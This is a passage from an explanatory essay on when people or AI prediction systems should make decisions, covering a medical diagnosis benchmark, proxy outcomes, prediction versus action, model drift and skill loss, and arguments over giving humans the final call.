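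The physicians and the system collected different information, so the comparison doesn't follow Meehl's ground rules. The system may have won by ordering better tests, by drawing better conclusions from them, or both. Researchers could find out by giving each the results of the tests the other chose. This would separate collecting information from combining it, as Sawyer did. If most of the advantage came from choosing tests, the system would have beaten the physicians at the part of the work in which Dawes thought people excelled.

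The physicians were generalists, and iNews24 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation doesn't establish how real patients would fare. In a case built from a written report, a doctor has already noticed and described the relevant signs. Someone at the bedside would have to find those signs unaided, but might also notice things that nobody wrote down. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could show how much these differences matter.

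The study compared the system with physicians but didn't test physicians who could overrule it. With the system right 83% of the time, a doctor would have to be about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, and then find the correct diagnosis, for overrides to improve accuracy.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

All four predictions assume that everyone agrees on what the judgment should predict. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the outcome in an organisation's records is often a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what people care about. A model may predict arrests instead of crimes, supervisors' ratings instead of job performance, or the cost of medical care instead of the need for it. One tool used in the American health system predicted costs, and Black patients received worse care as a result.

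When the recorded outcome is a proxy for the outcome that matters, a model can look better than a person who predicts the real outcome more accurately. Suppose a model's predictions correlate .60 with the recorded outcome, which correlates .50 with the outcome that matters. If the model is related to the outcome that matters only through the record, its real validity is .60 × .50 = .30. A judge with a real validity of .35 would correlate only about .18 with the record (.35 × .50). Measured against the record, the model would look more than three times as good as the judge.

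Guerdan and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of earlier experiments on AI advice examined such problems. So when studies find that people do worse than a stronger AI system, the people may sometimes have been trying to predict something else. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of bankers, who may consider a long relationship with a customer as well as the risk that a loan goes bad.

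This argument is easy to misuse, because a person whose predictions disagree with the records can always say they were aiming at something the records don't capture. Meehl's answer to doubtful exceptions applies here too. If the person can describe the real goal, researchers can often measure it in a small sample of cases, for instance by having doctors examine patients to see how ill they are instead of looking at the cost of their care. If nobody can agree on the goal, better prediction won't settle it, and the people responsible have to choose among values, as the Denver policymakers did when they picked a police bullet.

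### Predictions that are not yet decisions

A judge who knows that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date still has to choose between release, supervision, bail and jail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that organisations should evaluate a prediction system by its effect on people's lives, because an accurate prediction may lead to no useful action.

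Two programmes that identify students at risk of failing or dropping out had different results. At Georgia State University, data-based advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. A study of Wisconsin's early warning system for schools found little or no effect. The two studies had different designs, but one plausible explanation for the difference is that Georgia State's programme included advisers who acted on the data.

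One tool estimated how much each employment programme would help a jobseeker, which is what the decision requires, and recommended the best one. But in a randomized pilot, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Giving a person the final call can therefore stop a tool from having any effect, even when the tool addresses the right question. The pilot can't show whether the caseworkers were right to ignore the recommendations.

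The four predictions don't determine who should choose the action. Organisations can test this by experiment instead of relying on accuracy figures. They can randomly assign some cases to a rule that turns predictions into actions and others to people who see the same predictions, and compare the results. This is harder in courts and hospitals, where people may object to assigning serious decisions at random, though these decisions are usually left to whichever judge or doctor is on duty.

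### Changing conditions and fading skills

Many organisations buy prediction systems developed for a different population. Liu and colleagues report that when outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Rastogi and colleagues write that models often fail when new cases differ from the ones they learned from, while people have some grasp of causes, which can help them in a new situation.

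This is a good reason to have people supervise a system, but not necessarily to let them decide each case. By comparing a model's recent predictions with outcomes, a supervisor can tell that its accuracy has fallen from 85% to 70%, which no one could tell from a single patient, and can then switch it off. A doctor who hears that the hospital has a new scanner, or that a new virus is spreading, can also warn the people who maintain the model before the figures show a problem.

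If people stop making a judgment, they may lose the skill. Vaccaro and colleagues say the experiments they analyzed don't establish how working with AI affects learning or keeping skills, since most results concern performance on the task itself. The older research suggests that the loss might be uneven. People learn little from noisy outcomes about how to weight cues, so they may have little of that skill to lose. Noticing things in raw material, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray, probably depends more on practice, and it is the skill that makes a person useful alongside a formula.

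Splitting cases between people and an AI system makes it more important to keep people in practice. Under the division that Agarwal and colleagues calculated, radiologists would handle mostly uncertain cases and see few ordinary ones. As a precaution, people could judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI system's answer. This would keep them in practice and show whether they still know anything that the system doesn't.

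### Responsibility and the case for a human final call

In American medicine, a person usually makes the final call. As of 2020, 55 companies offered 119 AI products for radiology, and most were support tools. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration don't typically work without a doctor, and that there are legal obstacles to full automation.

Radiologists such as Curtis Langlotz, and the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, have argued that AI should assist people rather than replace them. People can catch a system's mistakes and may know the clinical context. Another argument is that someone must be answerable for a serious decision. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons and take a complaint further if the reasons are poor. On the practical side, Mellers, Lu and McCoy suggest in *Predicting the future with humans and AI*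 that people may resist a combination of human and algorithm less than an algorithm alone.

The case for giving the AI system the final call starts from the poor record of people who overrule formulas. Meehl thought people should overrule them very rarely. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton went further and said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Radiologists are still at work ten years later, and in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment they were still the better choice for cases where the AI system was uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* is more moderate, arguing that human involvement has repeatedly made decisions worse where the AI system is already stronger, unless someone has deliberately designed the collaboration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) objects to keeping a human "ceremonially" in the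 loop.

Responsibility is a weaker reason for giving a doctor the final call than it seems, because a hospital can be answerable for a rule it has adopted, just as it is for the machines it buys. A doctor who signs whatever the system recommends takes the blame for its mistakes without preventing them. Liability could also distort the doctor's judgment, for example if radiologists refused to lower an estimate for fear of being blamed for a missed disease. Agarwal and colleagues considered this possibility and found that radiologists did lower their estimates when the system was confident that a condition was absent, so fear of blame doesn't explain how they used its predictions.

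But responsibility also includes correcting mistakes about particular people, and the same duty is the best argument for parole hearings. It justifies a right of appeal to someone who can change the result, but not a general power for people to replace the system's prediction with their own impression.

The two sides disagree most about who bears the burden of proof. Meehl put it on the person who wants to depart from the formula, while medical practice puts it on those who want to remove the doctor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes settling several questions beforehand, including who is more competent at each task, who has information that the other lacks, and when people should give their opinion before hearing the AI system's. An organisation can answer these only if it records the two opinions separately and also records the outcome. In many workplaces the person sees the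 AI system's prediction first, so there is no independent human opinion to compare with it.
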